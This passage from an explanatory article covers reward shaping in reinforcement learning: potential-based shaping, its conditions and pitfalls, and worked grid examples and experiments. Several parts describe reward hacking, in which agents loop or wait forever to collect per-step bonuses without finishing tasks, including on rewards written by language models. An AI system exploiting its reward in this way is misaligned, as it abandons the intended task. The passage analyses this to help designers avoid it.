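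The 58.3 percent averages widely varying results, with a standard deviation of 47 points. When the team trained ten agents on one of the programs, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so luck in training evidently mattered much less than the choice of reward terms. In another grid world, LavaGap, the first-attempt rewards lowered success from 64.4 to 38.2 percent.

Wang and colleagues found two common faults. In one, the model misunderstood the environment, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for actions. In the other, which they call reward flooding, a small bonus on every step adds up until it outweighs the reward for finishing. One program for DoorKey-8×8 gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for each step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5 percent of the time.

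Another program gave the agent a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, then 0.01 for each step it held the key. After 20 steps, the agent had received as much reward for holding the key as for picking it up. In its first revision, the model removed the holding bonus and added a bonus for getting further across the map. The success rate in the short training runs rose from 29 to 67 percent, but because the model made both changes at once, removing the holding bonus may not account for all of the improvement.

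A one-time bonus is safer than a bonus on every step because the agent can't increase it by repeating a loop or delaying the end of the episode. In the two-route example, if the designer gives a bonus b only for the first arrival in a central state, the central route returns 8.1 + b and waiting forever returns b. The central route is then best for any b above 0.9, however large, because an agent that has collected the bonus gains nothing by staying. However, as Wang and colleagues note, a one-time bonus can still change which route is best.

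A one-time bonus also suits milestones better than styles. In a real room, an agent could step into the middle once, collect the bonus and go back to scraping along the wall. The agent should walk quietly or keep its distance throughout, so a designer will usually want to reward such behavior at every step, which is the form of reward that causes loops.

Warning the model beforehand may prevent many of these faults. When Wang and colleagues gave it a full description of the environment and told it to avoid repeated rewards, first attempts at DoorKey-8×8 averaged 79.2 percent. Later revisions brought no statistically clear benefit in any of six comparisons across three language models and two tasks. Automatic detection was less dependable. The team's program flagged possible hacking when the average reward was above 0.5 but success was below 20 percent. In a small test on a third grid world,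 success rose from 71 to 100 percent when they turned this check off, apparently because false alarms had led the model to remove useful terms.

### Is careful weighting enough?

Many working systems use a weighted sum, including the stealthy and zombie-like characters that Peng and colleagues trained. A team that finds a weight inside the window has solved its immediate problem, despite the theorem about hackable rewards.

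Finding a weight that works can take many training runs. Microsoft Research describes the usual procedure as changing the ratio slightly and running another experiment, and calls it "laborious and mind-numbingly boring". Suppose a designer in the two-route example starts at b = 0.01 and doubles the weight after every failure. The seventh run, at 0.64, is the first to produce the central route. Sestini and colleagues needed two to four hours to fine-tune their goalkeeper. At that rate, seven runs would take 14 to 28 hours one after another, although a team with enough computers could do them in parallel.

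Doubling works here only because the window's upper edge is more than twice its lower edge. If the detour passed through five central states instead of two, the window would shrink to between 0.76 and 1. Doubling would then take the weight from 0.64, which changes nothing, to 1.28, which makes the agent wait forever. The designer might reasonably conclude that no weight works.

Each new style needs a new search for the style reward's weight, because styles differ in the size of their rewards and in how often the agent can collect them. If a reward network learns the style from a designer's choices between clips, even another batch of choices can shift the rewards enough to make the old weight wrong. This can happen because comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the reward for an ordinary step.

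A single weight may also have to work on several maps. Suppose the agent from the two-route example must also play on a larger map, where both routes lead into a corridor that adds ten steps before Goal. The extra delay shrinks the value of reaching Goal to about a third, and the window moves down to between 0.17 and 0.35. This doesn't overlap with the small map's window, so no weight produces the central route on both maps. The windows are this far apart because γ = 0.9 discounts steeply. With γ = 0.99 they would mostly overlap, and a weight of 0.07 would work on both maps.

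## What does potential-based reward shaping guarantee, and why?

A designer who adds a plain style reward needs a weight large enough to change the agent's behaviour and small enough to keep the agent on its task. Potential-based reward shaping makes any weight safe for the task by changing the form of the added reward. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number saying how desirable it is to be there. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task reward plus

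F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The shaping reward is the discounted potential Φ of the state the agent enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, with this reward added, a policy is optimal for the total reward if and only if it is optimal for the task reward, a property known as policy invariance. The designer can choose almost any values for Φ and doesn't need to know the task reward or how the environment works.

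Unlike potential-based shaping, a plain style reward subtracts nothing when the agent leaves a state. In Klassen's row of positions, a bonus of 3 for each step to the right let the agent gain reward by going back and forth. Suppose each position instead has a potential 3 higher than that of the position to its left. A step right still adds 3, but a step left now subtracts 3. With the ordinary reward of −1 per step, a round trip totals −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

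### Why the added rewards cancel

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. The discounted sum of the added rewards is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The potential of s₁ appears twice, as +γΦ(s₁) when the agent arrives and as −γΦ(s₁) when it leaves, so it cancels. The same happens to every state between the first and the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and only its two ends remain:

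γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the path ends in a terminal state with a potential of 0, the first term is 0. If the path never ends, the first term shrinks towards 0 as N grows, as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In both cases the added rewards sum to −Φ(s₀).

The agent can't influence this amount, because it was already in s₀ before it chose anything. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every path from s₀ equally, and it shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount, even if the policy or the environment involves chance. The Q-values shift in the same way:

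Q with shaping (s, a) = Q without shaping (s, a) − Φ(s)

Φ(s) is the same for every action in state s, so the difference in value between any two actions stays the same, and so does their order.

Bellman's equation leads to the same result, and Klassen's slides present the proof in this form. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for Q*, then add γΦ(s′) outside the maximum and subtract it inside:

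Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max over a′ of (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))

This is Bellman's equation for the reward r + F, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. The equation has only one bounded solution when γ is below 1, so Q* − Φ must be the optimal Q-function for the shaped reward.

The shift applies to poor policies as well as optimal ones. If a policy falls 0.5 short of the best possible return under the shaped reward, it also falls 0.5 short under the task reward. This matters because training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy.

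### The two routes with a potential

In the two-route example, let Φ be b in both central states and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 0.9, shaping adds these rewards on the central route:

| Move | Added reward | Discounted to Start |
|---|---|---|
| Start to Centre 1 | 0.9b − 0 = 0.9b | 0.9b |
| Centre 1 to Centre 2 | 0.9b − b = −0.1b | −0.09b |
| Centre 2 to Goal | 0 − b = −b | −0.81b |

The last column sums to 0. An agent that waits in Centre 2 forever also receives 0.9b on its first move, but then loses 0.1b on every later step. Its total is 0.9b − 0.1b × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9b − 0.9b = 0. The wall route never enters a state with a potential, so its total is also 0.

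The returns are therefore 9 for the wall route, 8.1 for the central route and 0 for waiting forever, whatever the value of b. In Centre 2, going on to Goal is worth 10 − b and waiting is worth 9 − b, so going on is always better by 1. Even a potential with b = 1,000 does not stop the agent from completing its task, whereas a plain style reward with b = 1.2 made it abandon the task.

Potential-based shaping removes the loop, but it also removes the range of useful weights. A plain style reward with b = 0.7 made the central route best, but no value of b does that with shaping. Shaping can affect what the agent does during training, but once fully trained, the agent scrapes along the wall exactly as it did without a style reward.

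This fits the theorem about hackable rewards. The task reward and the shaped total rank all policies in the same order, so they can't conflict, but this also means the shaped total doesn't favor the central route.

### Are other added rewards safe?

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, an added reward for moving between states can make a suboptimal policy look best if it does not have the potential-based form. No other form is therefore safe in every environment, though a given reward may still be safe in a particular one. Bahrpeyma's (2026) review of the field, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that readers sometimes take the converse to mean that every useful added reward must be potential-based.

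Unlike potential-based shaping, the plain style reward does not guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. At b = 0.3, the wall route remains best on the small map, but the central route becomes best on the larger map, where a corridor adds ten steps before Goal. A designer who will only ever use the small map can add this reward without changing the optimal policy, but that may not hold if the map changes.

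In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) explains the converse using the discounted number of times an agent takes each action in each state. With potential-based shaping, these counts cancel out of the total whatever the transition probabilities are. To get the same cancellation with other forms, a designer would have to fit the added reward to the transition probabilities of one environment. Earlier proofs relied on hand-built counterexamples, and Grześ points out that his approach could generate any number of them.

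*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives an exact test for a single environment. An added reward is harmless to every possible task reward if and only if all policies are optimal when the agent receives the added reward alone. The plain style reward fails this test because waiting in Centre 2 earns 10b and the wall route earns nothing. With the potential-based version, every policy from Start earns 0, so it passes.

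That test demands safety for every task reward, while a designer usually has just one. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a given reward preserve its optimal policies. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal actions as the old one exactly when some function Ψ of the state satisfies

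expected value of (R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)) ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for every action that was optimal under the old reward and for no other action. Ψ is then the value of each state under the new reward. This allows far more changes than shaping does, including the plain style reward with b = 0.3 on the small map. The catch is that the designer must know which actions are optimal before checking the condition. A well-trained agent gives a good estimate of them, but not a proof.

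Skalse and colleagues also describe S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, adding 1 to the reward for reaching one state and subtracting 1 from the reward for reaching the other leaves the average unchanged. In the two-route example, each action has only one possible outcome, so redistribution can't change any reward the agent receives.

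A designer's freedom to change the reward depends on what the change must preserve. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives the result for the ranking of policies.

| What must stay the same | Changes that preserve it |
|---|---|
| The set of optimal policies | Any change that meets the condition with Ψ, which includes all those below |
| The ranking of all policies | Potential-based shaping, redistribution, multiplying all rewards by a positive number |
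| The action probabilities of an entropy-regularised agent | Potential-based shaping, redistribution |

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that shaping is also the only way to add the same constant to the return of every path from a given state. Unlike redistribution, shaping doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so a designer can keep the same potential when the map changes.

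### Agents that keep some randomness

The last row of the table concerns agents that many modern algorithms produce. An entropy-regularised agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied, so it doesn't always take the action with the highest Q-value. It picks actions with probability

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / (sum over all actions a′ of exp(βQ(s, a′)))

where β sets how strongly it favours better actions, and Q includes the expected future bonus for variety. That bonus depends only on the policy's action probabilities, so shaping doesn't alter it. The potentials cancel along every path as before, and each Q-value in state s falls by Φ(s). Every exponential in the formula therefore shrinks by the same factor, exp(−βΦ(s)), which cancels between the top and the bottom.

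Suppose β = 1 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, an agent uses the ordinary Q-values of 10 and 9 in Centre 2. It goes on to Goal 73 percent of the time and waits 27 percent of the time. Shaping changes the values to 10 − b and 9 − b, which give the same percentages. Doubling every reward changes them to 20 and 18, and the agent goes on 88 percent of the time. Multiplying rewards by a positive constant preserves the optimal policy but changes how an entropy-regularised agent behaves.

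### What can break the guarantee

The proof needs the potentials to cancel exactly, so the γ in the shaping formula must be the same discount factor that the agent learns with, as Devlin and Kudenko (2012) state in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. If the designer leaves γ out and rewards the change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the agent receives the correct shaping reward plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′). With γ = 0.9, the extra term is an unintended plain style reward of 0.1b for every arrival in a central state. At b = 12, the returns are 9 for the wall, 10.38 for the centre and 12 for waiting forever, the same as with a plain style reward of 1.2. A team can make the same mistake by changing the agent's discount factor during tuning and forgetting to update the shaping code.

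**A bounded potential.** In an endless episode, γ^N Φ(s_N) goes to 0 only if the potential grows more slowly than γ^N shrinks. Suppose the state includes a clock t, and the potential in the central states is b/0.9^t. The agent receives a shaping reward of b on entering Centre 1 and 0 for each later step it spends in the centre, so nothing cancels the b while it stays there. If b is above 9, waiting there forever gives a higher return than the wall route. A potential based on distance to the nearest wall can't cause this on a finite map, because it is bounded.

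With γ = 1, even a constant potential can change which policy is best if an episode can go on forever. The agent again receives b once and loses it only on leaving, so waiting forever is best for any b above 10. Klassen's slides therefore require that every policy eventually reaches the end when there is no discounting.

**The potential must be zero at terminal states.** This condition is the easiest to overlook, because the agent takes no action in a terminal state and the potential there may seem irrelevant. Grześ gives a case where an agent chooses between two endings. One pays a task reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other pays 100 and has a potential of 10. Starting from a state with a potential of 0, the agent receives 1,000γ for the first ending and 100 + 10γ for the second. It therefore prefers the ending with no task reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.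 With γ = 0.9, the totals are 900 and 109.

Even with a single goal, a nonzero potential at the goal can change the agent's best behaviour. Suppose the designer gives every place near a wall a potential of −20 and every open place 0. If Goal is near a wall and the code also gives it −20, the return is 9 − 0.81 × 20 = −7.2 for the wall route and 8.1 − 0.729 × 20 = −6.48 for the central route. Waiting in the open centre has a return of 0, so the agent never finishes. Setting the potential of Goal to 0 restores the original returns.

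Grześ had once suggested setting the last shaping reward to 0 instead, but this has a different effect. In the two-route example, it would cancel the final deduction of b, leaving the central route with an extra 0.81b. The agent would then choose the central route for any b above about 1.1. The designer might mistake this for a success of the method, even though the extra reward depends only on the last state before Goal. In a real room, an agent could collect it by scraping along the wall for most of the way and stepping into the open just before finishing.

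Training episodes often stop at a time limit, and Grześ shows that the potential must also be 0 wherever that happens. Otherwise, if episodes stop after ten actions, an agent that waits in Centre 2 until the end keeps 0.9¹⁰b, or about 0.35b. At b = 30 that is 10.5, more than the 9 from the wall route. Centre 2 can still have its usual potential in episodes where the agent only passes through it. Some learning algorithms don't treat a time limit as a real ending and add an estimate of the return that would have followed. That estimate already includes the later subtraction of b, so these algorithms should keep the usual potential at the time limit.

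**Matching times.** A designer might want to change the potential while the agent trains, for instance after giving new feedback. Devlin and Kudenko proved that this is safe if each potential is the one that applied when the agent arrived in the state:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrives in s and s′. All the potentials after the first then cancel in the sum, leaving −Φ(s₀, t₀). The proof doesn't require the potential to converge, though some researchers had believed that it must do so before the agent can.

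Suppose the central potential falls from 20 to 10 while the agent is in Centre 1. The agent received 18 on entering, and should receive 0.9 × 10 − 20 = −11 for moving to Centre 2 and then −10 for moving to Goal. These three rewards sum to 0 after discounting. If the code uses the new potential for both terms, the middle reward is −1 instead of −11, which adds 9 to the central route's discounted return. If this happened in every episode, the central route would have a return of 17.1 and the agent would learn to prefer it.

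The guarantee is also weaker when several agents learn together, as characters in a game might. Shaping then preserves the Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies where no agent can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko note that the agents can still reach a different equilibrium from the one they would have reached without shaping. Grześ shows that if the potential is nonzero at the end of an episode, shaping can even create a new equilibrium, in which two agents steer towards an outcome worth −10 although outcomes worth 9 and 10 are available.

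### Replay buffers, learned critics and reward normalisation

The theorem compares rewards and doesn't describe how an agent learns from them. Bahrpeyma writes that training systems often diverge from the formal guarantees at replay buffers, learned critics and reward normalisation.

A replay buffer stores past steps for reuse in learning. If the potential has changed since a step was stored, the program may recompute the shaping reward. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of doing this. Replacing both potentials with current ones is valid shaping for the current potential, although the agent then faces a series of slightly different problems instead of one. Updating only the arrival potential breaks the cancellation. If the central potential has risen from 10 to 20, a stored wait in Centre 2 would now receive a shaping reward of 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 instead of −1, so the agent could again gain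 reward by looping. These mistakes are hard to spot from a published description. For one recent method, in which a vision-language model periodically revises the potential, Bahrpeyma could not determine which recomputation the system uses and left its claimed guarantee unverified.

A critic is a network that learns to estimate returns. When the potential changes, so do the returns the critic must estimate, and the theorem on changing potentials doesn't guarantee that it can keep up. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) studied a demanding case in which the potential is the agent's own current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a number η. For an agent that stores its values in a table, they proved that learning converges if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005.

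Their experiments on 40 Atari games used neural networks and values of η from 0.5 to 10, and a value of about 2 worked best overall. All of these values are far above the proven limit for any usual discount factor, so the proof doesn't explain why the method worked. Even a fixed potential can behave differently in a network than in theory. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that adding a constant to the potential changes how effective the shaping is, although it can't affect which policy is optimal.

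Normalisation rescales rewards during training to keep them in a convenient range. Dividing the whole reward by a fixed positive number preserves the optimal policy, though it changes the action probabilities of an entropy-regularised agent. Many systems instead divide by a running estimate, which changes during training. A potential may then be added at one scale and subtracted at another, leaving a remainder much like the one from mismatched times.

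Subtracting the average reward is riskier in tasks that end. It adds the same constant to the reward at every step, and an agent that finishes early collects that constant fewer times. The constant would be harmless if all episodes went on forever. In the two-route example, adding more than about 1.1 to every reward makes waiting forever the best behaviour, whatever potential is used. A normaliser would do this in a game where penalties pulled the average reward below −1.1.

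## If the best policy stays the same, where does the style come from?

Potential-based shaping leaves the wall route optimal, so a fully trained agent should keep scraping the wall. But Microsoft Research used shaping to stop this behaviour, and reports that training then did better at both keeping the task reward high and displaying the style.

The workshop paper on the same project seems to disagree. In it, Aytemiz and colleagues write that shaping "doesn't change resulting agent behavior" but makes that behaviour much easier to reach. This could mean that the agent ends up behaving as it would without a style reward, which agrees with the theorem but would produce no style. It could also mean that the agent ends up behaving as it would with a well-chosen weight on a plain style reward. That would produce a style, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that behaviour.

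Microsoft Research writes in its blog post that shaping made it much easier to find an acceptable ratio of style reward to task reward. With exact shaping (shaping that meets every condition of the theorem) and complete training, every ratio would give the same best policy, so there would be no need to search for an acceptable one. Either the training was incomplete in some way or the shaping wasn't exact.

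### Shaping as a change of starting values

The theorem covers the policies that are optimal once learning is over, but a designer often watches an agent that is still learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, studied the effect of shaping during learning by comparing two agents that keep their Q-values in a table. One starts from some table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward. The other receives only the task reward but starts from Q₀ + Φ, so its initial values for each state s are higher by Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that the same experiences change both tables by the same amounts.

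The proof uses Q-learning, an algorithm that moves Q(s, a) a fraction of the way towards a target after each step. If the tables still differ by exactly Φ, the distances to the target are:

With shaping: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Without shaping: r + γ · max over a′ of (Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)) − (Q(s, a) + Φ(s))

Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so we can move it outside the maximum, and the two lines become identical. Both tables therefore change by the same amount and still differ by Φ. The same argument applies to every later step.

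The two agents also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing the Q-values within a state, since adding Φ(s) to all of them doesn't affect the comparison. Most common rules work this way, including always taking the best action and taking the best action except for an occasional random one. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming the same equivalence for neural networks, or for rules that depend on the absolute size of the values. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) restates the result for updates of the whole table at once, which are the easiest to follow by hand.

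### The style appears and then fades

Adding shaping with b = 2 to a trained agent is equivalent to raising every value in the two central states of its table by 2 and continuing to train on the task reward alone. The table already held the correct values for the task, so the increase is an error, which further training removes.

In the two-route example, we start from the trained Q-values, add the shaping reward and update all values at once with Bellman's equation. We call each such update a sweep.

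| Sweeps | Start: wall | Start: centre | Centre 2: go on | Centre 2: wait | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8.1 | 10 | 9 | Wall route |
| 1 | 9 | 9.9 | 8 | 8.8 | Goes to the centre and waits |
| 2 | 9 | 9.72 | 8 | 7.72 | Central route to Goal |
| 3 | 9 | 8.75 | 8 | 7 | Wall route |
| 4 | 9 | 8.1 | 8 | 7 | Wall route |

In the first sweep, moving to Centre 1 earns a shaping reward of 1.8, and the old value of Centre 1 is still 9, so the total is 1.8 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.9. That old value doesn't yet include the deductions on later steps, when the agent loses the potential it gained. By the fourth sweep, the values used at Start include those deductions, and moving to Centre 1 is worth 8.1 again.

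A larger potential doesn't prolong the behaviour the designer wants. With b = 20, after each of the first ten sweeps, the agent goes to the centre and waits there. After the eleventh it takes the central route, and after the twelfth it is back at the wall. The central route lasts exactly one sweep for any b above 1 and never appears for b below 1.

Real training changes the values in much smaller steps, so these phases would last longer and blur into each other. A designer could stop training during the phase when the agent looks right. The saved agent would keep its style because its weights no longer change, but further training on the same reward would remove it.

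Preference learning might also bring the style back. Suppose the values have settled and the designer's next batch of choices raises the central potential from 2 to 4. The central values are now off by 2 again, and the sequence repeats. A designer who keeps giving feedback could keep seeing the style even though it never becomes optimal.

Many agents have a critic and a separate policy network. For the step from Start to Centre 1, the learning signal is the reward plus the critic's discounted value for Centre 1, minus its value for Start. Without shaping, a trained critic gives 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9, which discourages the step. With b = 2, the signal is +0.9, which encourages it. The critic then lowers its value for Centre 1. If the value of Start stays at 9, the signal is 0 when the value of Centre 1 reaches 8, and −0.9 when it reaches 7. How far the policy moves towards the centre before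 the signal turns negative depends on how quickly the critic learns.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) point out in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that shaping leaves this signal unchanged if the critic's estimates are already lower by the potential Φ. Subtracting Φ from the critic's estimates before fine-tuning would therefore remove the temporary style altogether, at least if the program doesn't also normalise the rewards.

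### Actions the agent never tries again

A sweep corrects every value, but a real learner corrects an action's value only when it takes that action, so an error can last a long time. Suppose the designer gives Wall a potential of −2 and all other states 0. The agent always takes the action with the highest value and replaces the old value completely at each update.

On its first trip, the agent gets a reward of −1.8 for the step from Start to Wall, so the value of that action falls to −1.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 7.2. This is below the central route's 8.1, so the agent takes the central route from then on. One more trip along the wall would raise the value back to 9, because the agent has since learned that the step from Wall to Goal now gives a reward of 12. But it never makes that trip, so the style lasts even though the shaping is exact and the wall route is still optimal.

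This doesn't contradict the theory, because the proof that Q-learning finds the optimal values assumes the agent keeps trying every action. An agent that explores even occasionally should rediscover the wall in time. Still, a penalty may leave a longer-lasting style than a bonus, because a bonus draws the agent towards the states whose values it needs to correct. But Wiewiora notes that, for a new agent, low starting values can make the time needed to find the goal grow exponentially with the size of the problem, while high ones keep it polynomial in deterministic environments.

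Even adding a constant to the potential can change which actions an agent tries. Müller and Kudenko (2025) studied this in agents that learn from scratch, in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The potential must stay at 0 in terminal states, so adding a constant c in all other states changes the reward by (γ − 1)c on every step except the last. With γ = 0.95, a constant of 20 lowers the reward on each of these steps by 1. A new agent tends to repeat an action if the first result is better than its initial value estimate and to drop it otherwise, so the constant can make good first moves look bad or bad ones look good.

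Müller and Kudenko derived the shift that cancels this effect and tested it on a 25 × 25 grid. Their potential measured the distance to the goal, so it was a perfect guide. They tried starting values of −1, 0 and 1, with five training runs per setting. When the only reward was for reaching the goal, agents learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if the shift matched the starting value. With a reward of −1 for every step, some runs with the matching shift learned very quickly, but others kept returning to a place where a time limit had once ended an episode.

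They also tested agents with neural networks, using ten runs per setting. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole, the potential measured how upright the pole was. Agents learned faster than they did without shaping when the shift lowered the reward per step or left it unchanged, but scored close to zero when the shift raised it. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill and gets a reward of -1 at every step, agents solved the task reliably only with a shift of 0 or +1 per step. A shift of +1, which cancels the negative reward, worked best.

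An agent's behaviour during training may have little to do with the style that the potential describes. Suppose every state in the two-route example except Goal has a potential of 20, so the potential favours none of them over the others. After the second sweep and until the tenth, a fine-tuned agent leaves the wall and waits in Centre 2, only because that is the one place where it can delay the end of the episode. A team watching this agent might easily conclude that it had learned to prefer the centre.

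### Networks that only approximate the values

Taking the central route lowers the return by a tenth. With γ = 0.99 it would lower it by only a hundredth, and a neural network's estimates can easily be wrong by more than that. If the temporary effect of shaping moves such an agent to the centre, further training may not reliably move it back. A style is therefore more likely to last if it lowers the return only slightly.

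Khabibullaev and Dandekar showed how much exact shaping can affect what a network learns. They trained agents with PPO for 3 million steps to cross a 9 × 9 grid, with ten runs per setting. The agents could see only nearby squares. In one task, a line of lava with a single gap blocked the way. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest path around obstacles. The best policy was the same for all the agents, apart from a small effect of the time limit. After training, agents with a 7 × 7 view crossed successfully 76 percent of the time without shaping, 61 percent with the straight-line potential and 93 percent with the shortest-path potential.

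The better potential didn't always help. When an ordinary wall replaced the lava and the view shrank to 5 × 5 squares, three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned the task, while every agent without shaping learned it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the potential was slightly rewarding agents for each step of delay, so they added a constant to turn this reward into a penalty. Two of ten agents still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

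Early in training, shaping even encouraged agents to step into lava, which neither the task nor the potential was meant to favour. Both potentials were negative, and falling into lava ended the episode, which reset the potential to 0. Halfway to the goal, shaping with the straight-line potential gave about +0.5 for a step into lava and about +0.12 for the best step towards the goal. During the first 500,000 steps, agents with the 7 × 7 view died in lava in 53 percent of episodes with this potential and in 23 percent without shaping.

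These experiments measured task success in agents trained from scratch. They make it plausible that exact shaping can have lasting effects on a fine-tuned network, but they give a designer no way to choose those effects.

### Short-sighted planners

Some agents choose actions by planning a few steps ahead instead of relying on learned values for the whole future. If such an agent looks only one step ahead, moving from Start to the wall earns 0 and moving to the centre earns 0.9b, so it picks the centre for any positive b. In Centre 2, going on earns 10 − b and waiting earns −0.1b, so the agent continues to Goal as long as b is below about 11.1. This style doesn't fade, because when the agent chooses the centre, its plan doesn't include the later step where the potential is subtracted.

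The range of useful potentials narrows if the planner looks further:

| Steps ahead | Potentials b that give the central route |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 11.1 |
| 2 | 11.1 to 12.3 |
| 3 | 12.3 to 13.7 |

Below each range the planner takes the wall route, except that a one-step planner has no preference when the potential is 0. Above the range it waits in the centre forever. So a designer would again have to search for a workable range, and repeat the search after changing how far the agent plans.

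*Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) proves a general version of this. For a planner that looks H steps ahead, shaping changes each plan's return by γ^H times the potential of its last state, plus a constant that depends only on the starting state. Chess programs similarly score the position at which they stop calculating. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) finds the same term in training that cuts episodes off after a fixed number of steps.

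Because only the last state counts, shaping can influence where the planner tries to end up but not how it gets there. Suppose two ten-step plans end at the same doorway, one through the middle of the room and the other along the wall. Sorg and colleagues show that potential-based shaping adds the same amount to both, whereas an ordinary style reward could add different amounts. This is a serious limit for a style such as quiet walking, which depends on every step along the way.

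Looking further ahead also seems to reduce the benefit of guidance in practice. In *Integrating Potential-Based Reward Shaping into AlphaZero*, Boeckx and Neyt (2026) added shaping to the search of a system that learns Othello by playing against itself and searching through possible moves. They also trained its network to predict the potential. The modified system needed fewer rounds of training than the ordinary one to reach the top level of a strong Othello program, but the advantage shrank as the search grew. They switched shaping off for the tests, so the results show its effect on learning speed but not on style.

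### Routes that are equally good

Exact shaping doesn't even break ties. Suppose the central route took two steps, straight from Start to Centre 2 and then to Goal, so that both routes returned 9. Exact shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s), so both routes would still be optimal.

Shaping can still affect which route a learner settles on. Let b = 2 again, and let each update move a value only part of the way to its target. Once the agent has tried the centre, the value of going there rises above 9 and then falls back towards 9 without reaching it. An agent that always takes the action with the highest value therefore keeps choosing the centre. Since the central route loses no reward here, further training never makes the agent switch.

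This works only for agents that act on very small differences. An entropy-regularised agent, which keeps its choices varied, would drift back to the mixture of routes it had before shaping. To make such an agent permanently prefer the centre, the designer needs a reward that breaks the tie between the routes.

### Leaving out the discount factor

A style can also last because the shaping isn't exact. Microsoft Research describes subtracting the previous step's style reward from the current step's total reward, but doesn't mention a discount factor. Taken literally, this omits γ from the shaping formula, which leaves a small plain style reward in place.

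In the two-route example, this formula gives a return of 9 for the wall route, 8.1 + 0.19b for the central route and b for waiting forever. The central route is best for any b between about 4.7 and 10, however long the agent trains. With γ = 0.99, this range hardly changes (about 5 to 10), whereas the range for a plain style reward shrinks to roughly a tenth of its former size. Leaving out the discount factor could therefore make the ratio easier to find and produce a lasting style, which is what the team observed. It would also remove the guarantee, because an agent with b above 10 never finishes the task. But the discount factor may have been in the code and simply left out of a blog post for general readers.

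Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) dropped the factor on purpose in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They found that training was faster and more stable without it, and acknowledged that dropping it technically sacrifices policy invariance. Their experiment is still the most informative one about style, because it compares the same style rewards in direct and potential-based form.

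They trained a simulated two-legged robot, the MIT Humanoid, to run and turn at requested speeds. The basic reward encouraged the robot to match those speeds, move smoothly and stay within its physical limits. Three style rewards encouraged an upright body, a body height of 0.60 metres, and straight, symmetrical legs. They trained ten agents from scratch with the basic reward alone, ten with the style rewards added directly, and ten with the style rewards added as potentials.

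All three groups learned to run about equally well. The potential-based group earned slightly more of the basic reward and learned slightly faster. It differed more clearly in consistency, with a variance of 0.95 between its ten runs, compared with 1.91 for the direct rewards and 2.03 for the basic reward alone.

Robots trained only on the basic reward tended to run with their legs turned inward. Jeon and colleagues think this stance made early falls less likely and the robots then kept it, although it seemed to hurt their performance in fast turns. Both forms of the style reward corrected the stance. So a style can last under shaping when it also serves the task and ordinary training hasn't found it. The missing discount factor probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the plain style reward it left behind was at least 100 times weaker than the direct one.

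Body height turned out differently. With the direct reward, the robots ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target. With the potential-based reward they averaged 0.639 metres, a difference of nearly 5 percent of the robot's total height. The basic reward doesn't specify a height, and the shaped agents apparently settled on one that suited their running. Jeon and colleagues compare only these two groups, so it is unclear whether shaping influenced the final height.

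The team then varied the weight of each style reward from a tenth to ten times its normal value. Large direct rewards made the robots neglect the basic reward. The reward for an upright body did this most, because a running body has to lean and sway. Results were far less sensitive to the weight of potential-based rewards. Jeon and colleagues recommend them for this reason, which is good advice for a designer who mainly wants help with training. But a reward that does little harm at ten times its normal weight may also add little style, which is less encouraging for a designer who wants more of it.

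### Which styles can last?

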